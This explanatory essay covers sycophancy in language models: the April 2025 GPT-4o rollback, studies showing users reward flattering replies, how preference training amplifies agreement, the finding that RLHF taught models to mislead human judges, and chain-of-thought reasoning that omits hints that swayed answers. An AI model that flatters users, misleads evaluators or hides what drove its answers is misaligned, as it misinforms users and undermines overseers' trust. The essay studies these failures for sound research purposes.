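On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

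In its initial account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift.

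Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes like these can combine to favour flattery. Suppose the old reward scored an honest reply 0.12 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cut that lead by 0.05. Any one change would leave the honest reply ahead by 0.07, but all three together would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.03, and training would start to favour it.

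OpenAI missed the problem in testing. The new model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The user trial was particularly unsuited to catching this fault. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between responses, and usage, so they share the weakness of the reward signal OpenAI had just added. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the user trial results are good.

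### What company accounts can establish

Outsiders could see that ChatGPT had become more flattering, but only OpenAI could reveal which signals it had added and what its testers had said. OpenAI's admission that it released the update despite its testers' doubts is credible, since a company has little reason to invent it. The evidence about the cause is much weaker, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part".

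The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it supports the view that something in the update caused the problem but does not show which changes were responsible. To find out, OpenAI could train a version of the model with each combination of changes, which for three changes means eight versions, including one with none. Neither account reports such a test. It is also unclear how much the role of thumbs ratings changed, because the initial account describes them as an established part of training, while the later one says the update added a signal based on them.

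Long-term data from deployed systems have similar problems. Sharma and McCain's team, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of the company's chatbot, Claude, had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which a user might come to believe something false or let the model make a moral judgement or personal decision for them. The share of such conversations rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models.

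The new models may have contributed, but the increase happened over several months, and Sharma and colleagues list other explanations. For example, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of ratings may also have changed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and users rated 500 of the others to complain about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, those 500 ratings disappear and the share of worrying conversations doubles from 1% to 2%, although their number stays the same.

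### Do people reward agreement?

Experiments can test one part of OpenAI's explanation, that people give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the other two, people imagined a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply.

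People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. But they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the live conversations, their belief that they were right was 25% higher and their willingness to make amends 10% lower than with the disapproving chatbot.

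Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the replies caused the difference. But the experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of disapproval rather than their liking for approval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval, so a neutral condition was hard to create. The distinction matters little for training, because the agreeable response gets the better rating in either case.

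Ratings of real conversations fit this pattern. In the Claude data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential. Approval was also above average when the transcript suggested that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice against their own values, often because they expressed regret. People who have come to believe something false usually don't know it, so the developer can't rely on their ratings to reveal the problem.

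These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. Severe cases were also rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

A reward model may not favour everything that raw ratings do. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering responses, then used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses, to pick the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as responses picked without it. On these prompts, the reward model neither pushed Claude towards disempowering behaviour nor reliably discouraged it.

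### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when the reward model favours agreement. Developers normally reward the language model for high scores but penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the response's reward, and β is larger when developers give reward more weight relative to the penalty.

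Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 30% of the time. If raters prefer agreement to correction 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would raise that to 2.7%, so a low initial rate of agreement gives some protection.

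The strength of people's preferences matters as well as their direction. For example, an agreeing response might beat each of nine corrections with 60% of the votes but lose to a tenth, which gets 99%. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, but the corrections have the higher average reward because the one loss is so large. A few strongly preferred corrections in the comparison data can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

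Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

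They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement increased on the prompts where agreement raised the reward and decreased on the others. Only the strength of selection varied, so this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of a chatbot before and after an update. It also shows that optimizing for human preferences can reduce sycophancy when the reward is lower for sycophantic responses.

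As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at the original 30%. But a program has to recognize agreement, which can be subtle, and the language model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. They did not test this, but thumbs ratings do come from the person who wrote the prompt. If their suspicion is correct, a company could reduce the bias by having other people rate the responses.

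The evidence that people reward confident wording is less direct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied too heavily on answers that expressed certainty in every language tested, but the experiment measured reliance rather than ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), which is often cited on ratings, proposed that raters are more likely to accept a statement as true when it sounds assertive.

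### Approval without correctness

If raters make systematic mistakes, training on their ratings could make answers more popular without making them more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

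| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong judgements before | Wrong judgements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward model from general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. This was worse than tossing a coin, since each question had only two possible answers.

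These were small models by today's standards, and the judges had little time. The programming reward came from automatic tests that Wen and colleagues chose to resemble people's judgements, so only the reading results come from training on human ratings. The results are still a clear reason not to measure progress by approval, which rose in all three cases. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After training on feedback, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, but misleading language also became more common.

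Studies conflict on whether human feedback makes models more truthful. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on this test fell by an average of 25%. The two papers used different models, and the later one used multiple-choice questions rather than written answers. Most of the decline also came from the imitation step, before any preference comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the comparisons make models less truthful.

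### Written reasons and criticism

If the preferred response is both friendlier and more accurate, the comparison doesn't give the reward model enough information to determine which quality mattered. A rater who writes "the date in the other answer is wrong" removes that ambiguity, just as naming the bin does for the cleaning robot. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of such a comment they preserve, from the full text down to a single number.

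*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early method for learning from written feedback. A person criticizes a response, the model writes several revisions, and a program selects the one that best incorporates the criticism. The model then learns to produce that revision from the original prompt alone. This requires a model that can already follow criticism. When asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1.0%.

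Newer methods also train the model on the criticism. In one algorithm from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model answers a question, receives written feedback, and writes its own critique. It then revises the original answer twice, once using the feedback and once using its own critique. The total reward counts the original answer and both revisions, so a useful self-critique increases it. The model also learns to predict the feedback, as the agents in the odd-one-out experiments learned to predict explanations.

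Learning from criticism can encourage sycophancy. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models may learn to follow all critiques, including wrong ones. If every critique in the training data is right, accepting the critique is always the best response, and nothing trains the model to recognize when it should reject one. A user who replies "Are you sure?" to a correct answer may then get a wrong one. Training data could include mistaken critiques paired with responses that politely reject them.

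Models can also write critiques to help human raters. Wen's judges accepted many wrong answers, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and a critique that points to the faulty line of a program could save most of the ten minutes. But the rater must also judge the critique. In the web-agent experiments, a clearer display made checking faster but hardly more accurate. A fair test of critiques would therefore include correct answers and wrong critiques, and would count how often raters reach the right verdict.

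### Does a model's stated reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This explanation is useful for oversight only if it is faithful to what led to the answer.

Researchers often test this by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model answers B only when given the hint, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention that. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and others in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 models with publicly available weights, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

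Faithfulness also depends on whether a hint is harmful or helpful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader would therefore learn about most of the hints that could mislead the model, but would probably credit it with solving puzzles that it might have failed without help. Similarly, the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle stayed hidden as long as they were winning.

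Another kind of test changes the reasoning instead of the question. If changing a step leaves the answer the same, the model may not have needed that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes an experiment in which changes made after the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning no longer affected the answer. The model had apparently settled on its answer by then and used the remaining steps only to present it.

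The percentages from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on whether a passing reference to a hint counts as admitting its influence, which a program usually decides. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how sensitive the results are to this choice. Tests with hints also cover only influences that the researchers planted, so a high score does not rule out other, unacknowledged influences.

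Even so, the low scores show that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer. A sycophantic model could give plausible arguments for the user's view without mentioning that it would have argued the opposite for someone else. More human ratings would not necessarily fix this. Raters can judge whether the reasoning is clear and each step follows, but they can't tell whether it is faithful without seeing how the model answers when the user's opinion is different.
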